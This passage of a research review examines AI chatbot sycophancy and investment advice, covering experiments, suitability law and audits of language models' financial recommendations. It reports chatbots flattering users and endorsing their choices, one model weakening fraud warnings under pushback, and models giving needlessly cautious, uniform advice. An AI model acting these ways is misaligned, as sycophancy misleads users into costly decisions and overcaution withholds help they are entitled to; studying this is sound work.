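The chatbots also differed in how sycophantic they were. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot still gave 38% of its considerations to the other side, whereas Cheng and colleagues' agreeable chatbot endorsed what the user had done. This difference could matter, because the gap between opposite-leaning people shrank by 0.22 standard deviations when 62% of considerations were supportive, but by only 0.03 when 77% were. If this trend were linear, then roughly speaking, the benefit would disappear at about 80%, and a chatbot that raised only supportive considerations would widen the gap by about 0.24 standard deviations. The last figure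 is a guess, because Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test anything that one-sided. Consistent with the trend, though, people converged less on those of the 30 decisions where the chatbot was more one-sided.

The subject probably matters too. A chatbot can explain how tax bands work, but its only information about a quarrel comes from the user. Much of what it can offer is therefore its verdict. It could still ask how the other person saw things, but Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies were less likely to do this.

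Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may be more harmful where people's identity is at stake. Their results neither confirm nor rule this out. They found no clear difference between moral decisions and others, but the moral decisions involved sharing a few dollars with a stranger, which is very different from admitting fault to a friend.

Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, most of which affected participants' pay, whereas Cheng and colleagues mainly recorded how right people felt and what they intended to do. People don't always act on their intentions, and someone who feels entirely in the right may still apologise to keep the peace.

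These differences may also explain why the two studies seem to conflict on whether people like sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred an agreeable chatbot to a critical one, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. People may like some agreement, but not more than an ordinary chatbot already gives them.

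Bo and colleagues' results suggest that much of the harm comes from users not getting useful help. Their novices improved the programs very little with the agreeable chatbot. Similarly, when the chatbot was extra sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants decided much as if they had consulted nobody. People who would otherwise have asked a knowledgeable friend are worse off as a result. Worse, Greubel and colleagues show that a chatbot can persuade people to make mistakes they would have avoided on their own. A sycophantic assistant could do the same to someone only leaning towards a bad plan, by supplying persuasive arguments they hadn't thought of.

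### Following advice in daily life

People may choose differently on a researcher's website than in their own lives, so Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked participants what they did afterwards. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, asked 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal matter concerning health, work or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

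The researchers had told participants to treat the advice with caution, but they found no clear link between the stakes of the advice and the chance that people followed it. A language model graded the stakes of the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people reported following advice with high or very high stakes. People were most likely to follow advice on moderately serious problems, but even for the most serious ones, 62% said they had followed it.

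These figures show that the chatbot had considerable influence, but they don't show over-reliance, because the advice was mostly sound. A filter checked every reply and made the chatbot rewrite any that looked harmful. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all replies to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these. People who use assistants without such a filter might be just as willing to follow the advice, and some of it would be worse.

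Participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Most of the problems they raised were relatively minor. "Following advice" could mean something as small as going for a walk, and the high rate in the hobby group suggests that people readily say they followed advice.

The advice doesn't seem to have brought lasting benefits. At the follow-up, people who had discussed a personal problem had no higher well-being than those who had talked about hobbies.

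Luettgau and colleagues found no overall link between the chatbot's sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. In an unplanned analysis, they found that people followed advice more often after conversations with more flattery. But the experiment didn't vary flattery, so the people who drew more of it from the chatbot may have been keener to act anyway. The effect of personal information is clearer because the researchers assigned it at random. Giving the chatbot details about the participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

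### Novices, experts and regular users

Bo and colleagues recruited novices but no experts to compare them with. Greubel and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison between people who chose well on their own and people who didn't. Without advice, 87.7% of those who invested at least 67 units a period, for whom Fund B was better, chose correctly, compared with 28.1% of those who invested less, for whom Fund A was better. People with higher financial literacy were more likely to invest at least 67 units.

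Good advice helped the weaker choosers more. When the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund, their success rate rose from 28.1% to 74.4%, while that of the stronger choosers rose from 87.7% to 95.0%. Bad advice hurt the stronger choosers more, reducing their success rate to 48.4%. The weaker choosers' rate fell to 15.8%, a smaller drop because most of them would have chosen wrongly anyway. Greubel and colleagues therefore doubt that financial literacy alone protects people from biased advice.

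The split does not cleanly separate experts from novices, though. An investor who always picked the lower percentage fee would have been right in the stronger group and wrong in the weaker one, without understanding the fees in either case. Some of the strong choosers may have been novices using a rule that happened to work, which would also explain why a chatbot could talk so many of them out of their choice.

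Experience with assistants also seems to matter. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the agreeable chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of students who used AI often, though these students were no better at noticing the sycophancy. Regular AI users in Conlon and Schwardmann's study also converged more than infrequent users, perhaps because they discounted the slant. Luettgau and colleagues found that more experienced users followed advice more often. Regular users may therefore correct for sycophancy better but also rely on assistants more, which helps them only when the advice is good.

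Research since August 2026 gives some further evidence on expertise, but the new studies don't vary sycophancy. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three comparably promising shares, discussed them with an AI system that argued for a preassigned ranking, and then ranked them again. When the system tailored its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. Participants didn't rate the tailored system as any more correct or trustworthy. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with less investment expertise were easier to sway. But several rankings were defensible, so people who moved towards the system's ranking weren't necessarily making a mistake.

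In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of personal finance decisions. One AI adviser gave advice every time, while another withheld advice on some decisions, which the researchers picked at random. Both gave equally good advice. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the adviser sometimes withheld it, whereas people who considered themselves non-experts tended to accept less. The researchers suggest that withholding advice spares confident users from having to compare every recommendation with their own judgement, but leaves less confident users without help they want. The researchers measured how expert people felt, which may differ from how much they knew.

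Novices and experts also seem to work with AI differently. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied 20 professionals. The novices more often copied and pasted, handed work to the AI and reviewed the results superficially. The experts more often broke the work into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically. This is consistent with novices being more exposed to bad advice, but the sample is small, and the experts may have had different habits before they used AI.

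A direct test of whether sycophancy harms novices more than experts would randomly assign people from both groups to an agreeable or a critical assistant, on a task with a correct answer. Until someone runs it, the only evidence that novices are harmed more comes from Bo and colleagues' study of students and from indirect comparisons.

### Age, stakes and length of use

None of the five main experiments studied minors, put large sums or anyone's health at risk, or followed people through months of use.

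| Experiment | Participants | Time with the assistant | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | US residents, average age 38 | One reply or eight turns | Imagined disputes or fairly mild past conflicts |
| Bo and colleagues | Students aged 20–23 | 10–15 minutes per chatbot | Success at an exercise, for a fixed payment |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | US adults, average age 43 | About three minutes per decision | Mostly small bonuses; some choices were hypothetical |
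| Luettgau and colleagues | UK adults | 20 minutes | Real personal matters, mostly minor |
| Greubel and colleagues | Members of an online research panel | Up to ten messages, most often one | Less than 10p on the choice of fund |

Luettgau and colleagues found that younger adults followed the chatbot's advice somewhat more often than older ones. A difference between adults of 30 and 60 is weak evidence about 15-year-olds, though teenagers might also follow the advice more often.

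Larger stakes could change the results in either direction. People with more to lose might check an assistant's advice more carefully, or they might be more anxious for reassurance. Luettgau and colleagues saw no sign of extra caution, but they had few serious decisions to examine and couldn't ethically have created them.

Months of use could also weaken or strengthen an assistant's influence. Users might learn to allow for their assistant's slant. But an assistant that stores earlier conversations has far more information about its user than the chatbots in these experiments had, and even a few personal details made people more likely to follow a chatbot's advice.

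## Suitability rules for investment advice and their record

Human investment advisers also learn personal details about their clients, and the law requires them to use those details. Suitability is an investment adviser's legal duty to recommend only what fits the client's circumstances, aims and capacity for loss. This duty bars an adviser from endorsing a bad plan just because the client likes it, so it is the closest thing in existing law to a rule against sycophancy.

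### The American rules

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's *2111. Suitability* imposes three duties on anyone at such a firm who recommends a security or an investment strategy:

- **Reasonable-basis suitability:** The adviser must understand the product's risks and rewards, and have good grounds for believing that it suits at least some investors.
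- **Customer-specific suitability:** The adviser must have good grounds for believing that it suits this customer, given the customer's age, finances, tax status, aims, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk.
- **Quantitative suitability:** A series of recommended trades must not be excessive when taken together, even if each trade would be suitable alone.

Advice to hold a security also counts as a recommendation. The adviser has to gather enough information before recommending anything. The adviser can skip an item in the customer's profile only with a specific, documented reason to think it irrelevant. Firms can't escape these duties with a disclaimer.

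In June 2020, an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest replaced Rule 2111 for brokers' recommendations to retail customers. It keeps versions of Rule 2111's three duties and also requires brokers to act in the customer's best interest, weigh costs, and disclose or limit their conflicts of interest. A broker who recommended the worse of two funds to earn a commission, as some human advisers did in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, would probably breach the regulation.

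These rules apply only when someone makes a recommendation. For options, firms also have a duty to customers who choose their own trades. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-15*, a firm must specifically approve each customer for options trading before it accepts an order. It must seek details of the customer's knowledge, investment experience, age, finances and aims.

### The European and British rules

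The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018 and requires different checks depending on whether a firm gives advice. An advising firm must do a suitability assessment of the client's knowledge and experience, finances (including ability to bear losses) and aims (including tolerance for risk). If the client won't supply this information, the firm can't make a recommendation.

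A client who buys a complex product, such as an option, without advice gets only an appropriateness test, which checks whether the client knows enough to understand the product. If the client fails, the firm must give a warning, but the client can still go ahead. Firms can skip the test when a client asks to buy a simple product, such as ordinary listed shares.

The United Kingdom kept similar rules when it left the EU and has since added a lighter form of help called targeted support. A full suitability assessment is expensive, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British investment firms, estimates that advice and guidance leave about 23 million people underserved. Since 6 April 2026, the FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) has allowed firms with the right permission to make suggestions designed for groups of people who share characteristics. For example, a firm might suggest a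 diversified fund to customers who hold a lot of cash and won't need it for ten years.

Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025) reports that a firm offering targeted support must have reasonable grounds to believe it will leave clients better off than no support would. This is a much weaker requirement than individual suitability, because a suggestion can be good for most of a group but bad for a member with an unusual problem that the firm didn't ask about.

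### A student with his tuition money

Suppose a 19-year-old American student has $6,000 for tuition, due in four months, and wants to put it into call options. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price up to a set date. The share he has in mind costs $100, and the right to buy it for $100 at any time in the next two months costs $5. His $6,000 therefore buys options on 1,200 shares, which would cost $120,000 to buy outright. The bet is leveraged, meaning that a small movement in the share price produces a large gain or loss on his money.

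If the share ends the two months at $110, each option is worth $10 and he doubles his money. If it ends at $103, each option is worth $3, so he gets back $3,600 and loses 40% of his tuition, even though he was right that the share would rise. If it ends at $100 or below, he loses everything.

When a customer asks a broker whether an investment is a good idea, the broker's questions follow from the customer profile in the rules. These questions can be detailed. FINRA's *IM-2860-2. Diligence in Opening Options Accounts*, an older options rule, required firms to record how many years a customer had traded, how often, in what amounts and in which products.

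| What the adviser asks | The student's answer, and what follows | What a different answer would change |
|---|---|---|
| When will you need the money? | In four months. He would have no time to recover from a loss. | If he didn't need it for ten years, the adviser could consider shares or funds. |
| What other savings and income do you have? | $400 and a part-time job. He couldn't replace the $6,000. | With $60,000 elsewhere he could afford the loss, but he would still need to understand the product. |
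| Do you have debts, dependants or tax to think about? | A student loan, no dependants and little tax. The loan makes a loss harder to absorb. | Dependants would reduce his capacity for loss further. |
| What do you want to achieve? | To double the money and cover next year's fees too. Wanting a high return doesn't make him able to bear a loss. | If he mainly wants to be sure of paying this year's fees, options work against his own aim. |
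| How would you feel about losing it all? | He says he could live with it. This doesn't outweigh the deadline or his lack of savings. | If the idea alarmed him, that alone would be a strong reason against options. |
| What have you traded, and for how long? | Shares, for two months. He has little basis for judging an option's price. | If he claimed four years of options trading, the adviser should doubt it, since he would have started at 15. |
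| What happens if the share rises only slowly? | He thinks he would still make money. He has missed one of the main risks. | A correct answer would show some understanding, but he would still need the money in four months. |

Call options suit some investors, so the recommendation could pass the first of the three duties, but it clearly fails the second. Rule 2111 also forbids any recommendation unless the adviser has good reason to believe the customer can afford it, and Regulation Best Interest leads to the same result. The third duty would matter if the adviser proposed many small trades instead. Thirty trades at $20 each would cost $600, so the student would need to gain 10% to break even.

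The adviser should therefore tell him to keep the money somewhere safe until the bill arrives. The student can still ignore this advice and apply to trade options on his own. If he gives the same answers on the application, the firm has good reason to reject him.

In the EU, an unadvised client in his position would face only the appropriateness test, which covers knowledge and experience but not what the money is for. A finance student who understood options perfectly could pass it and then lose his tuition money. Only a suitability assessment is designed to identify products that a client understands but that are still wrong for him.

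An adviser has to ask a student when he needs the money, but an AI assistant could answer his question about options without learning that he has a tuition bill to pay. Novices often leave out decisive facts, so the duty to ask may protect them more than the duty to give a sound answer.

### How the rules have worked

Checks of this kind depend on a firm's willingness to question the answers it receives. In June 2021, FINRA fined Robinhood Financial, a brokerage with a popular trading app, $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, plus interest. These were the largest penalties FINRA had ever imposed. Robinhood consented to the findings without admitting or denying the charges.

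FINRA found that Robinhood had failed to check customers properly since it began offering options in December 2017. The firm relied on algorithms it called "option account approval bots", with little human oversight, and these often approved people whose answers were inconsistent or illogical. Thousands of approved customers either didn't meet the firm's own criteria or had accounts with clear warning signs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robinhood to pay $70-million penalty after regulator says it misled millions* (2021), some were under 21 but claimed more than three years' experience of trading options, which would mean they had started before they turned 18.

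Robinhood also gave customers false information about how much cash they had and whether they could trade with borrowed money. One customer who had switched off borrowing took his own life in June 2020, after the app showed him an inaccurate negative balance. He left a note expressing confusion about how he could have bought securities with borrowed money.

The case shows that regulators can act against a company whose software approves inexperienced people too readily, but that they may act late. Robinhood's faulty approvals went back three and a half years. Punishing the firm also didn't necessarily compensate the people it should have turned away. FINRA attributed more than $7 million of the repayments to misleading information and more than $5 million to system outages, which leaves little or nothing for customers who lost money after the bots wrongly approved them.

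Robinhood's failure concerned people who traded without advice, but research on human advisers gives reason to doubt that even individual advice fits clients closely. In *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues studied Canadian advisers, who also have to recommend suitable investments. Clients' characteristics, including age, risk tolerance, time horizon and financial knowledge, explained only about 12% of the variation in how much of their portfolios was in shares. Adding the identity of the adviser raised this to about 30%.

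The advisers' own portfolios strongly predicted what their clients held. An adviser who liked risky investments tended to put clients in them too. The adviser still mattered when the researchers compared the same client's portfolio under different advisers, so adventurous clients choosing adventurous advisers probably doesn't fully explain the pattern. Clients paid about 2.5% a year for this limited tailoring, 1.5 percentage points more than for funds that adjust their risk as the investor ages.

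Conflicts of interest don't seem to fully explain poor investment advice. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers made the same mistakes with their own money as with their clients'. They traded often, chased recent winners and bought expensive funds, and they kept doing so after leaving the industry. Rules against conflicts of interest can't do much to stop advisers from recommending poor strategies they sincerely believe in.

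Human financial advisers can also be agreeable when it earns them money. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained actors, posing as clients with different portfolios, to advisers in the Boston area. Advisers tended to support clients who were chasing past returns, a habit that generates fees. But they often argued against a low-cost, well-diversified portfolio of index funds, which was sensible but earned advisers little.

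None of these studies shows that suitability rules are useless. The rules may keep advisers from making the worst recommendations, and comparing advised clients with one another can't reveal the disasters they prevented. The rules also leave advisers wide discretion. Many mixes of shares and bonds could suit a 40-year-old saving for retirement, so advisers can follow their own tastes without breaking the rules. The student's plan, by contrast, lies well outside any reasonable range. Suitability rules are probably better at blocking fragile plans like his than at producing the best portfolio for each client.

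Human advisers' record on ordinary portfolio advice is a fairly low standard for AI assistants to meet. An assistant could easily be cheaper than a Canadian adviser and tailor its suggestions more closely. Audits of assistants' answers are needed to find out whether they also avoid the disastrous recommendations.

### When an assistant counts as an adviser

The legal answer depends partly on who gives the advice. FINRA's rules bind brokerages and their staff, so they don't cover an AI company that isn't a brokerage. A separate American law, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, covers anyone whose business includes advising others about securities for compensation. It exempts genuine publications, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied the exemption to newsletters whose advice was impersonal. An assistant that answers a paying subscriber's question about his own tuition money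 seems much less likely to qualify, because its advice is personal.

In the EU, investment advice means a personal recommendation about a transaction in a financial instrument, whether the client requests it or the firm volunteers it. A recommendation counts as personal only if the firm presents it as suitable for the person or bases it on that person's circumstances.

British regulators have addressed chatbots most directly. In its March 2026 report on the limits of its powers, the FCA stated that people who use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude "aren't receiving regulated advice". If an answer is wrong, they can't take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman or claim from the industry's compensation scheme. But a language model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice probably falls under the FCA's rules.

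The FCA's distinction depends on what the company built the tool to do. Fatchett disputes the FCA's conclusion in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, though he accepts that there are "genuine legal complications". British law partly supports his doubts. A company that isn't already authorised by the FCA can need authorisation to advise, by way of business, on the merits of buying a particular investment, even if the advice isn't tailored to the person. The definition concerns the advice itself, which a tool with many other uses can still give.

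*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), an FCA-commissioned study of AI and retail finance, found the existing framework broadly sound because it applies to activities whatever technology a firm uses. But Sheldon Mills expected difficulties once an AI system recommends and a person decides, because personalised recommendations would probably resemble regulated advice but might fall outside the rules. He urged the FCA to review general-purpose assistants within three to six months of his July 2026 report. The FCA would then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the law or leave things as they are.

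On 19 October 2026, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said the regulator was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), she asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial answers but set no deadline. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports that she also said the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice was becoming blurred.

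The case for treating assistants as advisers is that they can do the same job. An assistant can ask about a user's debts, name a fund and suggest an amount, and a user who follows bad advice loses the same money whoever gave it. Regulated firms told Mills that they can't offer such personal help without meeting duties that AI companies don't face. Users may not realise that they have less protection with an assistant. EconoTimes reports that in an FCA survey of 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who invested or were thinking about it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated.

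The main argument against a licensing requirement is that it could reduce access to advice. Mills notes that only about 9% of UK consumers receive traditional regulated advice, and that assistants could give personal help to many of the rest. AI companies might respond by making their assistants refuse to discuss investments at all, and people who can't afford an adviser would then lose a source of help that may often be good. Users can also ask a general-purpose assistant almost anything, so its maker can't control the conversation the way a firm controls a purpose-built advice service.

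Distinguishing education from advice would avoid some of this drawback. Explaining how options work is education, and Rule 2111 excludes general financial information as long as it doesn't include a recommendation of a particular security. Telling the student to buy a named option with his tuition money is advice in any ordinary sense. The distinction is hard to apply through authorisation, which a company needs before it gives any advice, because an assistant can move from education to advice within one conversation.

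Suitability rules are harder to apply to sycophancy, because an agreeable assistant may never propose a trade. FINRA doesn't define "recommendation" and judges each case on its facts and circumstances. American regulators consider whether a message could reasonably be seen as a call to action and would influence an investor to trade, and they are more likely to find a recommendation when the message is tailored to the customer. If the student said he was buying the options and the assistant called it a smart, well-timed move, that endorsement could meet the standard. Helping him fill in the order without comment probably wouldn't, although the assistant's silence could do as much harm.

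The disclaimers Rusu requested would address only part of the problem. They could correct the belief that someone regulates the answers, and people who know they have no route to compensation may look for a second opinion. But a brokerage can't discharge its duties with a disclaimer, and for good reason, since adding one to a reply doesn't establish when the student's tuition is due.

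## Audits of assistants' investment advice

Researchers audit an assistant by sending it test questions and grading the answers, usually without a real investor. Some audits test for suitability by giving a model a complete client profile and checking which facts change its recommendation. Others test whether a model resists a bad investment, or how it answers the vague questions that people actually write.

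### Whether models use a client's circumstances

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the same 1,000 invented client profiles. Each profile included the client's age, income, savings, debts, dependants, investment experience, timeline and stated tolerance for risk. They varied these facts independently, so an older client was no more likely than a younger one to be rich. For each client, each model divided the money among a list of 20 products that ranged from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

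Ross and Lo then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the allocations from the profiles, and measured each fact's share of the predictive weight, s. Their concentration score is the sum of s² over all the facts. It equals 1 if one fact carries all the weight, and 1/k if k facts carry equal weight. GPT-4o's allocation to shares scored 0.78. Almost all of that score came from stated risk tolerance, which carried 88.2% of the weight (0.882² ≈ 0.78), so the rest of the profile had very little effect on the allocation.

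GPT-5.4 drew on more of the client's profile. Risk tolerance carried 55.3% of the weight in its allocation to shares, and the amount of ready money the client had mattered most in its allocation to cash. Yet its portfolios were more alike across clients than GPT-4o's, with an average overlap of 0.36 compared with 0.26, where 1 means identical. When Ross and Lo required the models to search the web first, all four spread the money more widely, but three also gave different clients more similar portfolios.

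Some earlier researchers considered it broadly appropriate for a model to follow a user's stated risk tolerance, which is central to portfolio theory. Ross and Lo object that people report their tolerance unreliably, overstating it when markets are rising and understating it after losses. Stated tolerance also measures only willingness to take risk, while suitability depends on capacity for loss too. The student who wanted to buy options with his tuition money said he could live with losing it all. A model that relied mainly on that answer would recommend a risky portfolio to someone who couldn't afford the losses.

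However, these weights are averages over many clients. A model could follow risk tolerance in most cases but recommend less risk in the few where a loss would be disastrous, and the average would barely change. Ross and Lo's profiles also don't include anyone like the student, because the youngest client was 25 and the shortest timeline was one to five years.

A second audit, *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), is somewhat more reassuring. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each chose one of three portfolios for 1,000 hypothetical investors, five times per investor. The portfolios held 30%, 60% or 90% in shares and the rest in bonds. Risk tolerance strongly affected every model's choice, but so did the time until the investor would need the money. Goals and income had smaller effects.

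Each model gave the same answer all five times for between 83% and 92% of investors. But the three models agreed with one another on only 72.9% of investors, and someone who consults a single assistant can't see when another would have disagreed. Claude picked the most cautious portfolio 27.8% of the time, compared with 48.7% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT and Gemini chose safer portfolios for people saving for education than for otherwise identical people saving for retirement, while Claude chose riskier ones.

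This audit also provides little evidence about fragile plans. The profiles left out savings, debts and investment experience, which are among the main facts an adviser needs to judge whether a client can bear a loss. Even the safest portfolio held 30% in shares, so no model could give the student the right advice, which was to keep his money in cash.

### Caution is not suitability

A model can give many people the wrong advice by recommending safe portfolios to everyone, though this may look responsible. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, compared models with 190 professional advisers at private banks in Western Europe, surveyed in 2019 and 2020. Advisers and models read the same descriptions of ten fictional wealthy clients and chose one of seven portfolios for each, from lowest to highest risk.

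That draft covered only ChatGPT and Gemini. The published study covers nine models, according to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026). Most were more cautious than the human advisers, though some newer ones recommended more risk. One GPT-5.2 set-up closely matched the advisers' spread of recommendations. With the most cautious set-up, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, 18% less than the £230,700 expected under the average human recommendation.

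The safer portfolios only slightly reduced long-term volatility (how much returns swing up and down). In the earlier draft, moving one step down the scale of seven portfolios lowered expected return by about one percentage point a year but changed ten-year volatility by only about 0.35 points.

Fees largely cancel the advisers' advantage. The two sums above correspond to growth of about 4.27% a year with the advisers and 3.24% with the most cautious model. If the model's advice is free, an adviser who charges more than the difference of 1.03 percentage points leaves the client with less than the model would. At a typical fee of 1%, the adviser's client ends up with about £190,300, which is £1,200 more than with the model.

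The advisers' choices are an imperfect standard, because advisers who held more shares themselves were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios. In the earlier draft, Gemini's recommendations similarly followed the adviser's own portfolio when the prompt described it. Removing that description stopped this but made Gemini even more cautious. The estimated loss from caution also depends on assumed future returns and on clients being rich enough to wait out a fall in the market.

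Most of the AI set-ups responded less than the advisers did to differences between clients, and this finding matters more for suitability. A uniformly cautious model would give the student roughly the right advice, but only by luck, because it would give much the same advice to a 25-year-old with secure savings and 40 years until retirement. That client would probably miss a good deal of growth by following it. If an audit reports only the average level of risk, readers can't distinguish a uniformly cautious model from one that adapts to its clients.

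### Fraud and enthusiastic investors

The audits above gave models neutral profiles, so they didn't test whether a user's enthusiasm can sway the advice. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested this with seven models and 12 investments. Three were ordinary low-risk funds, three were risky but legitimate products, and six were frauds or offers too implausible to endorse, such as one promising 40% a year with no volatility. The simulated investor asked for an honest assessment in half of the 3,360 conversations and was already keen to invest in the other half.

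A separate model, GPT-4o, scored each reply from 0 for no warning to 5 for an unambiguous warning of fraud. For the six worst investments, the average score was 4.57 with neutral investors and 4.64 with enthusiastic ones, so enthusiasm didn't weaken the warnings. Powdthavee also asked 1,201 US adults to play the adviser. The table shows how often each group endorsed an investment in its first reply.

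| Type of investment | Models | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary low-risk funds | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Risky but legitimate products | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Frauds and implausible offers | 0% | 13–14% |

The models clearly did better on fraud. But they endorsed sound funds less than half the time, which again suggests that caution isn't the same as good judgement. They did match their warnings to the risk, giving almost none about the low-risk funds.

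Next, the investors pushed back, for instance by saying that they had done their research or that other people were investing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded with slightly stronger warnings. GPT-4o mini's warnings about the worst investments weakened by an average of 2.33 points, from 4.37 to about the level of moderate caution. In one conversation, it dropped its warning entirely and gave the investor a checklist for going ahead.

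Even so, models switched from declining to endorse an investment to endorsing it in only nine of 3,350 observations. GPT-4o mini mostly gave way by warning less, which an audit that counts only endorsements would miss. An investor who hears a strong warning and then a checklist may reasonably conclude that the problem has gone away.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had a different weakness. It warned strongly about obvious frauds, but its warnings about the risky but legitimate products averaged only 1.93, compared with 3.60 for Claude. It was also weaker on offers where no single detail revealed the fraud. These problems appeared before the investor applied any pressure, so training a model to resist pressure wouldn't fix them.

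The lay people were also more likely than the models to stop warning the investor under pressure. Depending on the type of fraud and the opening, 15.7% to 25.5% of those who had given a warning said they stopped, compared with at most 7.9% of the models' conversations. Most of these people had scored well on a financial literacy test, but none took part as a trained adviser, so the comparison is more relevant to asking a friend than to paying a professional.

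Powdthavee suggests that safety training may override the tendency to agree when the signs of fraud are clear. That would fit the results, but the experiment didn't test it. An instruction to maximise user satisfaction weakened warnings by 0.44 points on average but didn't remove them. The models were several generations old by late 2026. Newer ones may be less affected by pressure, but the mixed record on sycophancy in general is a reason to test this rather than assume it.

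Real investments are rarely such textbook cases. Call options are dangerous for the student because of his circumstances, which he may not mention, and a model can't identify that danger from the options alone.

### How users' own questions affect the advice

Audits that use complete profiles don't show how users' own prompts affect the advice they get. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write their own prompts. Each person described their finances, then asked how much to spend over the next year and how to divide their savings between shares and safer options. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount.

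The researchers then simulated 1,000 people following GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. Each year, the simulation gave each person a prompt written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced any figures in it with that person's own. GPT-5.2 replied in up to 200 words, and a second model converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew random changes in pay, employment and investment returns before the next year.

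In one example, a 26-year-old earning $68,810 wanted to enjoy life more without using up savings. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, regular investing in broad index funds and a separate account for fun. The second model converted this advice into $17,845 of saving for the year, including $12,445 in diversified shares.

Following the advice would improve on what most respondents were doing. A third of them owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, nearly everyone owned shares and had built up more than $10,000 by age 30. The gains came largely from following the advice year after year, since a single round of advice would raise share ownership by only 5–10 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

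The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. When a job loss cut income by about half, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about as much, even for people with savings they could have used. In their own prompt, the researchers gave full financial details, stated their assumptions and told the model to act as a professional adviser. The model then recommended smaller cuts and an earlier recovery in spending.

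Missing financial details don't seem to explain most of that difference. When the researchers added them to people's own prompts, the advice after a job loss hardly changed. The framing of the professional prompt probably explains more of it. If so, novices might not get the advice an expert would, even if a form collected their income and savings.

Prompts from less financially literate people led to $46,000 less wealth at age 60, a gap of 4.1%. "Less financially literate" here means getting at least one of five test questions wrong, so the group probably includes many people with a fair grasp of money. The gap arose because the model recommended that this group put slightly less into shares, although it also recommended that they save a little more.

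Stanford Graduate School of Business attributes the gap to prompts that gave less detail about the person's finances and so drew less personalised advice. Less wealth on average does not necessarily mean worse advice. Some of these people may have asked for safer investments because they wanted them, and a portfolio with fewer shares also carries less risk.

Experience with AI made a larger difference. Prompts from people who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth at 60, almost entirely because the model's advice had them saving less. So people who are new to assistants may get worse answers, as well as being less able to judge them.

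A model's advice can also depend on who the user seems to be. Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. The female label lowered the recommended allocation to diversified shares by 0.54 percentage points in a given year. Prompts written by women led to an allocation 0.96 points lower than those written by men, whatever the label. So most of the gap came from what people wrote, and some from the model's response to the label. The researchers didn't run an equivalent test for financial literacy.

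These gaps are modest compared with the benefits of the advice, and GPT-5.2 often raised important points that users had left out. Only 6% of people mentioned ready access to cash, but GPT-5.2 brought it up in 84% of replies, usually by recommending an emergency fund. Such advice could help someone like the student even if he forgot to mention his bill.

The simulation is much less informative about how assistants respond to users' bad plans. Its users asked for advice instead of proposing a plan, and earlier experiments suggest that assistants are most agreeable when users state a view first. The simulation also excluded borrowing and leveraged bets, so no user could stake a house or a year's tuition on one investment.

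The kind of question also affects the advice. In the simulation, people who held individual shares kept only about 2–3% of their wealth in them. But when researchers asked assistants to pick shares, the portfolios were concentrated in large, successful technology companies, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026). The chosen companies received nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm. A novice who asks which shares to buy may therefore get a much riskier answer than one who asks how to invest, and may not realise that the second question is better.

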